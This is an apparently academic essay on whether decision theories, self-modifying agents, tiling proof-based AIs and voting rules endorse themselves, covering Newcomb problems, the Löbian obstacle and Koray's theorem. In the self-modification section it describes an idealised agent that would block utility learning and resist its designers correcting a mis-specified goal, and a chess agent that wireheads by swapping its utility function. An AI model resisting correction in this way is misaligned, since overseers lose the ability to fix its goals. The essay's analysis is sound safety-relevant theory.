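The argument depends most on the fourth step. Pettigrew grants that someone might have good reason to avoid a correct theory that was too complicated or took too many resources to apply. He excludes such reasons from his test by assuming that people apply each theory perfectly and without using any resources.

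A defender of risk-weighted theory could still reject the fourth step by denying that a plan made up of correct choices is always correct. On this view, it is right to choose A over B and C over D, but wrong to plan on both choices before knowing which one will arise, because the plan carries different risks from either choice alone. Schwarz says something similar about the causal agent in Newcomb Insurance, whose best plan differs from her best individual acts.

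Pettigrew and colleagues object that such a theory leaves people in a dilemma. The client may tell her stockbroker to pick Safe and then, if she faces the choice herself, find that according to her theory she should pick Risky. Ulysses also wanted to prevent his later choice, but he expected the Sirens to change his desires. The client's desires and her opinion of the company haven't changed. She has learned only that the choice has arisen, which has nothing to do with whether the company will go bust.

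They compare her theory to an example from David Lewis's "Immodest Inductive Methods" (1971). Lewis called an inductive method immodest if, by its own estimates, no rival is more accurate. A method that rates a rival above itself is like a consumer magazine that rates itself unacceptable and tells its readers to buy another magazine. Lewis concluded that its readers "could not possibly trust" it completely after that.

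The word "completely" leaves room for a reply. A magazine could be reliable about toasters and wrong about magazines. Similarly, a defender of risk-weighted theory might say that it is correct for ordinary choices but that nobody should use it to choose between theories. Pettigrew and his colleagues answer that risk-weighted theory evaluates options only by the probabilities and utilities of their outcomes. The client's choice between instructions is a choice between lotteries with exactly the same probabilities and payoffs as those in Allais's original example. Someone who wants her to use the theory for those lotteries, but not for her instructions, has to explain why they should be treated differently. That seems hard to me, since the theory's appeal depends partly on its verdicts about those lotteries.

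The client could also avoid the conflict by changing her opinion of the company when she learns that the choice has arisen. But this news is not evidence about the company, and Pettigrew and his colleagues think this solution is possible but has drawbacks.

A third reply is that few people will ever have the uncertainty that causes the trouble. Someone who is certain which problem she will face never finds fault with her theory, because any theory that selects the right option is as good as any other. Pettigrew can't answer that a merely possible failure is enough, since he has argued that people aren't irrational just because some conceivable set of bets would ruin them. Instead, he and his colleagues checked risk functions with exponents from 0.5 to 2 and many distributions of utilities. In each case, the person would prefer a risk function with a different exponent. They have no general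 proof, so risk-weighted theory might still recommend itself for some plausible combinations of beliefs and risk function.

Finally, the client could be resolute and keep to whatever plan she made before the choice arose. Her choice between Safe and Risky would then depend on whether she would have had £1 million or nothing if the choice had not arisen, even though she knows that it has. Someone who thinks that past risks can matter may accept this. But being resolute means using the theory to choose a plan and then ignoring what the theory recommends when she acts.

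### Newcomb's Problem and the scope of the norm

Expected utility theory passes Pettigrew's test only because the set-up makes the state of the world independent of what the person chooses. In Newcomb's Problem, the state is the Predictor's forecast, which is not independent of her choice in this way. Pettigrew left open whether causal and evidential decision theory would pass a test that included such problems. In the handout, he worries that every theory designed for them may undermine itself.

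The causal agent who would pay on Monday for a rewrite seems to confirm this worry, but Pettigrew and colleagues think her case differs from that of the stockbroker's client. The causal agent gets a fuller box by changing how she will choose, and so faces a better problem, whereas the client has the same investments to choose from whichever instruction she leaves. They therefore suggest a narrower norm, which applies only if a person's choice of theory neither affects nor gives evidence about the problems she will face or the value of her options. Two-boxing doesn't violate this norm.

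The proof by contradiction has no such limit. If it can never be irrational to use the correct theory, then causal decision theory can't be correct, since on Monday it recommends that the agent stop using it. Parfit would reject that premise because he holds that a true theory can recommend that people make themselves irrational. A causal theorist could also keep the premise and treat the lost million as a drawback of using her theory, like the effort of applying a complicated one.

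Pettigrew needs such an exception anyway, because without one the Alphabetical Box would refute expected utility theory. His test avoids such cases by scoring each theory only on the utility of the option it selects. Yudkowsky would accept the exception for the Alphabetical Box but not for Newcomb's Problem, because Newcomb's Problem is decision-determined. He therefore expects more of a correct theory than Pettigrew's limited norm requires.

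### Satan's Apple and the Binding Principle

In 1982, the philosopher Brian Skyrms observed that choosing a decision rule for a series of problems is itself a decision problem, and that a rule may recommend itself for one series and a conflicting rule for another.

Meacham takes up Skyrms's idea and first sets aside cases in which someone wants a different rule, but not because of a fault in her current one. Someone who knows how a coin landed, but expects to forget before she can bet on it, may wish for a rule of betting on the side that came up. Someone who cares about other people's happiness, but expects to care only about money later, may wish for a rule that doesn't depend on her future values. An alcoholic might want to follow a rule of going to the bar and not drinking, but stays at home because he doubts he would keep to it. Meacham therefore considers only people who remember their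 evidence and update on it properly, whose values don't change, and who expect to follow their rule.

Even for these people, neither standard theory always recommends itself. Evidential decision theory fails to do so in the Transparent Newcomb Problem. Meacham's example for causal decision theory is Satan's Apple, a case from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne that involves no predictor.

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before. He offers Eve the first piece after one minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so he has offered her every piece by the two-minute mark. Each piece gives her utility equal to its size, and the whole apple gives her 1 unit. But if she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden and lose 10 units.

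Eve thinks her decision about each piece has no bearing on her other decisions. A single piece can't change whether the total is infinite, so taking a piece always leaves her better off than declining it. She therefore takes them all and ends up with −9. If she had declined every piece, she would have had 0, and if she had taken only the first hundred, she would have had almost 1 and stayed in Eden. Before the first offer, she would prefer a rule that stops after a hundred pieces.

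An evidential agent with the same beliefs would also take every piece. Expected utility reasoning can therefore undermine itself even without a predictor, if there are infinitely many choices. Pettigrew's test doesn't reveal this because people in it face only one problem.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame Eve's inability to bind herself, not her decision theory. If she could irrevocably commit to a plan, she would commit to taking some finite number of pieces. Meacham calls the general form of this defence the Binding Principle, which says that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves.

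By "binding", he means that at each stage the agent can also choose any complete strategy for the rest of the series and go straight to the outcome it would produce. Causal and evidential decision theory then both recommend themselves. This is almost automatic, because every strategy is now an option and each theory already tells the agent to take the best option. Eve commits to a finite number of pieces, and the evidential agent, before she sees what is in the boxes, commits to leaving the $1,000.

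If the Binding Principle is true, failing to recommend itself does not count against either theory. The principle would also protect risk-weighted theory from much of Pettigrew's criticism. Someone who could bind herself before knowing which problem she would face would commit to B and D and have no reason to wish for another theory.

Meacham rejects the principle because adding options changes the problem. Eve's theory leads her to disaster in her actual situation, and it is no defense that she would have done well in a different one. He compares her to the man in the Death in Damascus case, who would be better off with a coin that Death can't predict but still needs advice if he doesn't have one. Meacham adds that omniscience would also be useful, but nobody thinks this excuses a theory that gives bad advice to people who aren't omniscient.

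He accepts a weaker principle, that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. That principle doesn't help the standard theories, because his own cohesive theory permits Eve to stop after finitely many pieces.

Meacham's claim about self-recommendation is still weaker than Pettigrew's. He calls it a good feature of a theory, and regards its absence in cases like Eve's as a prima facie reason to look for an alternative. On his view, a theory that undermines itself could be the best available if its rivals had worse faults.

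## Proved results on procedures that choose procedures

Pettigrew proved that expected utility theory permits its own use if a person's choice of theory has no bearing on the state of the world. Theorems about self-modifying machines and about voting also give conditions under which a procedure for choosing procedures will choose itself.

### Agents that can rewrite themselves

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that can replace its own program. At each step, the agent acts and installs the policy that will make its next choice, then receives an observation from the environment. Each policy bases its choices on everything the agent has done and observed so far. The agent's utility function scores each step from 0 to 1, and the weight on these scores shrinks by a constant factor with each step.

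Such an agent could value the future in three ways:

- A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, but predicts its later acts as if its present policy would still be choosing them.
- A realistic agent judges the future by its present utility function and predicts its later acts from the policies it will actually have.

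Their example is a chess program that discovers a bug in its interface. The bug lets it swap its utility function for one that gives every outcome a score of 1. Suppose it has one game left to play, scores 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and has a 60% chance of winning. After the swap, it would have no reason to prefer one move to another, and its chance of winning might fall to 5%.

| Agent | Value of leaving itself alone | Value of the swap |
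|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ignorant | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | 0.6 | 0.05 |

The hedonistic agent makes the swap. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it may ruin its own program by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to leave itself alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that if this agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic standard, every policy it later installs will choose acts as good, by the original utility function, as the first policy would have chosen. The agent may still rewrite itself to run faster. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an optimal agent will not modify itself if it makes changes only for a strict improvement. The later theorem covers every optimal agent, however it breaks ties.

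The proof goes step by step through time. Suppose that the agent's current policy is choosing optimally, but that it installs a policy π′ that would act badly after some observation. Compare this with performing the same act and installing the original policy π₁. After that observation π₁ does strictly better than π′, and after any other it does at least as well. Every observation e has some chance of occurring, so

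Σ P(e) × V(π′ after e) < Σ P(e) × V(π₁ after e)

where V is the expected utility from then on. The agent could have done better by installing π₁, which contradicts the assumption that it was choosing optimally. So an optimal policy installs only policies that act optimally, and these do the same in turn. The conclusion covers only situations that the agent can actually reach. A later policy may contain bad instructions for situations that its own acts rule out.

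The proof also requires exact optimisation. Suppose an agent weights each day's results at 90% of the previous day's and accepts any plan within $1 of the best. It counts a $103 loss 44 days away as just under $1 today, so it may install a policy that will incur that loss. If the original policy were still choosing on that day, it would refuse to give up more than $1.

### What the environment may respond to

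Both sides of the inequality use the same probabilities P(e). This rests on an explicit assumption that what the agent observes may depend on its earlier acts and observations, but not on which policy it has installed. Everitt and colleagues call the assumption mainly technical, and think it reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. The theorem in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) similarly requires that the environment have access to the agent only through observations and actions. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) also keeps the assumption. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three assumptions behind the 2016 result: the agent uses its current utility function, it can predict how a modification will affect its policy, and its reward function does not endorse modifications. The list omits the assumption about observations,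 which matters most in problems with predictors.

The proof fails when an agent's policy affects what she is likely to observe, as in Parfit's Hitchhiker. A policy of paying the driver costs the traveller $1,000 if she finds herself in town and makes no difference if she finds herself still in the desert, so by the comparison in the proof, she should never install it. But the driver responds to her policy, so installing it makes her more likely to find herself in town, and the better chance of rescue is worth far more to her than the $1,000. The theorem also does not cover the Transparent Newcomb Problem or Soares and Fallenstein's blackmail problem, in which the blackmailers study an agent's code before they decide what to do.

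The ordinary Newcomb's Problem fits the model if we treat the contents of the closed box as something the agent observes after it acts. If the probability of a million depends on the act, the agent takes one box on Tuesday and has no reason to rewrite itself on Monday. If the probability is the same for both acts, the agent takes both boxes, and rewriting itself on Monday can't help because the Predictor in the model can't respond to the rewrite. In both cases, the early choice agrees with the late one. The theorem is therefore compatible with the causal agent's wish for another algorithm, because the agent wants that algorithm for its effect on the Predictor, which the model excludes.

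Even within the model, some algorithms do not endorse themselves. Designers often make a learning agent act randomly now and then to discover more about its surroundings. These acts usually lower its expected utility by its own estimate, so a realistic agent may remove them. If its designers meant its utility function to change as the agent learned more about their wishes, the agent would want to stop the learning. It would also resist their attempts to correct a badly specified utility function. The theorem guarantees that the agent will keep serving its original goal, even if that goal is wrong.

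### The Löbian obstacle

A realistic agent must work out what its successor will do. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, show why this is hard for an agent that acts only on proof. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a machine of this general kind, the Gödel machine, which rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) calls this requirement a proof-carrying gate. Agents "tile" if they approve of successors built like themselves, the way tiles repeat a pattern.

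A hypothetical agent controls a panel of buttons and presses a button only if its proof system proves that pressing it is safe. The agent is considering handing control to a successor with the same proof system and rule, which would press exactly the same buttons as the agent would.

The system proves that pressing one of the buttons, a red one, is unsafe. Before handing over, the agent wants to prove that its successor won't press it. The successor would press it only if the system also proved that pressing it was safe, so the agent has to prove that no such proof exists. A system that proved both statements would be inconsistent, so the agent is trying to prove that its own system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The agent therefore can't prove that its successor will avoid a button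 it has proved unsafe.

Löb's theorem extends this result to every button. Let S be the statement that pressing some button is safe, and let □S now mean that the agent's system proves S. To trust its successor with the button, the agent needs to prove □S → S, that if the system proves the button safe, then it is safe. According to Löb's theorem,

if the system proves □S → S, then it proves S.

The agent can therefore be sure of this only for buttons it has already proved safe. To approve the successor for the whole panel, it must prove that every button is safe, including the red one.

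The agent lacks the proof that its own rule requires to approve the successor, though it doesn't disagree with any decision the successor would make. It can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Suppose the agent reasons with ordinary arithmetic plus an extra axiom that whatever arithmetic alone proves about a button's safety is true. It can then prove that a successor using arithmetic alone will press only safe buttons. But this successor would refuse some buttons that the agent would press, such as one wired to a bomb that goes off only if a computer finds a contradiction in arithmetic. The agent would press that button because the extra axiom lets it prove that there is no contradiction to find.

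So the agent will accept an algorithm that disagrees with it about some buttons and reject one that agrees with it about all of them. This violates the agreement requirement, even though nobody has predicted the agent's choice or rewarded it for its method. The weaker successor would have the same difficulty with a successor of its own type. If an agent starts with ten axioms of this kind, each justifying trust in the system below it, it can pass control down ten times before the axioms run out.

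### Ways around the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical constructions that avoid the obstacle, but thought these only partly solved the underlying puzzle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second agent think but not act. The first agent then has to accept only particular judgements that an act is permissible, not every judgement the second agent might make. In a self-modifying machine, this could mean forbidding it to rewrite certain parts of its code.

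*Working through a small tiling result* (2025) considers a program that accepts successors it can prove safe. The program fails to prove itself safe, but a small change to the rule lets it accept itself. Real machines can search only for proofs of limited length, so a proof's length matters as well as its existence. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists a related question as open: given a proof of □S → S with a certain number of symbols, how long might the shortest proof of S have to be? It raises this question about programs that decide whether to cooperate, not about successors.

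Agents that act on probabilities can avoid the obstacle. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit this observation to Stuart Armstrong, who did not show that such agents would approve of their successors. *Understanding Trust* sketches theorems that they would, for several versions of updateless decision theory. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* restates one of these theorems as the claim that an updateless agent never assigns higher expected utility to modifying itself than to its best ordinary act.

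The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The agent must have coherent probabilities and be logically omniscient, so it knows every logical consequence of what it believes. It must expect its later choices to be the best ones and to fit with its present choice. The theorem also assumes fairness, meaning that a modification that would force a certain act tomorrow must have the same expected utility as leaving the program alone today and choosing that act freely tomorrow. This resembles the earlier condition that a commitment and the act it selects go with the same probabilities. An evidential agent fails to meet that earlier condition in Newcomb's Soda.

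Omniscience is an awkward assumption here because the agent has to know how much its later choice will be worth without yet knowing which act it will choose. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to replace this assumption with learning, so that any advantage the agent sees in modifying itself shrinks to zero on average over many rounds. The proof also requires other conditions on how the agent's choices interact. In a discussion of *In defense of open-minded UDT*, a participant who knew of no tiling theorem for updateless decision theory called its reflective consistency only a conjecture. The discussion also includes the view that the conjecture is probably false. The 2025 theorems partly answer this doubt for agents that meet their assumptions.

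### Voting rules that choose themselves

A voting rule takes people's rankings of some candidates and returns a winner. A society can also use a voting rule to choose its voting rule. In *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, Koray (2000) asked which rules would choose themselves if voters ranked rules only by the candidates each rule would elect.

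*Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, by Koray and Slinko, gives an example with only three voters and five candidates in which the Borda rule does not select itself. Under this rule, a voter's favourite candidate gets 4 points, the next gets 3, and so on down to 0.

| Points | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a | a | e |
| 3 | b | b | b |
| 2 | c | c | c |
| 1 | d | d | d |
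| 0 | e | e | a |

Candidate b wins with 9 points to a's 8. Suppose that the only alternative to the Borda rule is to let voter 1 decide, which would elect a. Voters 1 and 2 prefer a to b, so they prefer letting voter 1 decide. Voter 3 prefers the Borda rule. When the Borda rule is used to choose between these two procedures, a first place is worth 1 point and a second place is worth 0, so it selects the dictatorship of voter 1 by 2 points to 1.

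If we add three more rules, which elect c, d and e respectively, the voters will rank the five rules as they rank the five candidates. The Borda rule elects b, so it will then select itself. Whether it selects itself depends on which other rules are on the list, much as Abby's choice depends on how many algorithms her friend offers.

In another of Koray and Slinko's examples, nineteen voters choose among four candidates, and four common voting rules each elect a different one. Voters again rank the rules in the same order as the candidates they elect, so each rule selects itself. A society that started with any of the four would therefore have no reason, by that rule's own standard, to replace it.

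Koray calls a voting rule universally self-selective if it selects itself whatever the voters' preferences and whatever finite set of rival rules is available. Voters are indifferent between rules that would elect the same candidate, and a rule counts as selecting itself if it does so under at least one way of breaking these ties. Koray's theorem covers rules that are neutral, meaning they ignore the candidates' names, and unanimous, meaning they elect any candidate whom everyone ranks first. With three or more candidates, such a rule is universally self-selective if and only if it is dictatorial, meaning it always elects one particular voter's favourite.

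A dictatorship is universally self-selective because the dictator ranks rules by what they elect, and no rule can elect anyone he likes better than his favourite. To show that every other rule fails in some case, Koray derives from a universally self-selective rule a way of ranking all the candidates that respects unanimous preferences and does not let the order of two candidates depend on how voters rank a third. Kenneth Arrow had proved that only a dictatorship can meet such conditions. For neutral and unanimous rules, universal self-selectivity is also equivalent to this kind of independence combined with strategy-proofness, which means that no voter can gain by misreporting her preferences.

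The theorem requires a rule to select itself over even absurd rivals. Koray and Slinko therefore consider a society whose constitution excludes any rule that might elect a candidate when everyone prefers some other candidate. This barely helps, because a rule that selects itself from every sufficiently varied set of the permitted rules must either be dictatorial or always elect one particular voter's least favorite among the candidates left after removing any that everyone ranks below some other candidate. In the example with five candidates, everyone prefers b to c and d, so only a, b and e remain. A rule of the second type that singles out voter 3 elects a, which voter 3 likes least of the three.

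### Constitutions that survive their own votes

Barberà and Jackson, in *Choosing How to Choose: Self-Stable Majority Rules and Constitutions* (2004), use a weaker condition. In their model, a society will vote on whether to keep the status quo or make a change, and a voting rule is the number of votes, s, that the change needs. They call a rule self-stable if, for every other rule, fewer than s voters prefer that rule to the present one. A self-stable rule therefore doesn't need more support than its rivals.

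Voters choose the rule before they know which side they will be on, but each knows how likely she is to favour the change. Once they know their sides, another vote on the rule would have no effect. Suppose six of ten voters turn out to want the change. If the rule requires five votes, the change passes, and its four opponents are too few to amend the rule. If the rule requires seven, the change fails, and its six supporters are too few to amend the rule. Like the causal agent facing Newcomb's Problem, these voters can gain only by choosing early, though no one is predicting what they will do.

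A rule can be self-stable even if most voters would prefer a different one. In one of their examples, four of ten voters each have a 1% chance of favouring a change and the other six each have a 99% chance. The six would most like a threshold of four votes, because if exactly four people support the change, those four almost certainly all belong to the six, so each of the six has about a two-thirds chance of being a supporter. The other four voters would most like a threshold of eight. A threshold of eight is self-stable because lowering it takes eight votes and only six voters want to. If the threshold were six, those six voters would lower it, because they would have enough votes.

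Some societies have no self-stable rule. Suppose three of five voters each have a 1/2 chance of favouring the change, the fourth has a 3/8 chance and the fifth has a 3/16 chance. Their preferred thresholds are 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4.

| Votes needed | Who would change the rule |
|---|---|
| 1 | All five would raise it |
| 2 | The fourth and fifth would raise it to 3 |
| 3 | The first three would lower it to 2 |
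| 4 | The first four would lower it to 3 |
| 5 | All five would lower it |

In every row, the amendment has enough support to pass under the existing rule, so no rule lasts. The society can solve this by using a separate rule for amendments. If ordinary decisions need two votes and amendments need three, the fourth and fifth voters can no longer raise the threshold. Barberà and Jackson call such a pair of rules a constitution and prove that every society has a self-stable one. For example, a constitution that requires a majority for ordinary decisions and unanimity for amendments is always self-stable.

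But a separate amendment rule doesn't always bring stability. California used to require a two-thirds majority to pass school bonds, though a simple majority could change that requirement. In 2000, 53.4% of voters chose to lower it to 55%.

Barberà and Jackson say they want to know which constitutions last, not which are better. Their condition is closer to reflective consistency than Koray's because it keeps the existing rule unless another is preferred. But it measures preference by counting votes, so a threshold of eight votes can survive even when six of the ten people who live under it want a different one.

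### One ranking or many

A voting rule combines the rankings of many people, but a decision algorithm serves the ranking of one agent. Koray's theorem therefore doesn't show that decision algorithms tend to reject themselves. With a single voter, the only unanimous rule is to give her what she ranks first. This rule is a dictatorship, and it selects itself for the same reason that Gloria and an expected utility maximiser select themselves. No alternative can be better than the best available option by the standard used to choose that option.

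The theorems about single agents differ in how they make the value of a procedure equal the value of its decisions. In the self-modification theorem, the environment responds only to acts. In Gloria's problems, it can also respond to predictions of what she decides. Pettigrew assumes that choosing a theory has no bearing on the state of the world, and the 2025 tiling theorems assume that an act has the same value whether it is forced or free. Koray's voters meet a similar condition, since they rank voting rules only by the candidates those rules elect. Most voting rules still fail his test, because a rule may combine conflicting rankings of the candidates in one way and the resulting rankings of the rules in another.

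The agent at the panel of buttons has one goal, and its proof system affects its world only through the buttons it presses. It fails to approve of its own kind because it can't establish what its successor will do. A law that allowed for all these cases would be much narrower than the one Yudkowsky rejects. Under such a law, an agent would not prefer another procedure to its own if it ranks results by one fixed standard, always picks the best available option by that standard, can work out what each procedure would lead to, and gets results that depend only on what the procedure selects.

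Koray's theorem may still be suggestive about a person whose standards conflict. Someone with a set of probability functions has several rankings of her options, one for each function. If she follows E-Admissibility, she can avoid undermining herself by always using the same function, which in effect makes that function a dictator. The parallel is loose, because Koray's rules use only voters' rankings of the candidates, while a probability function also determines how much better one option is than another.
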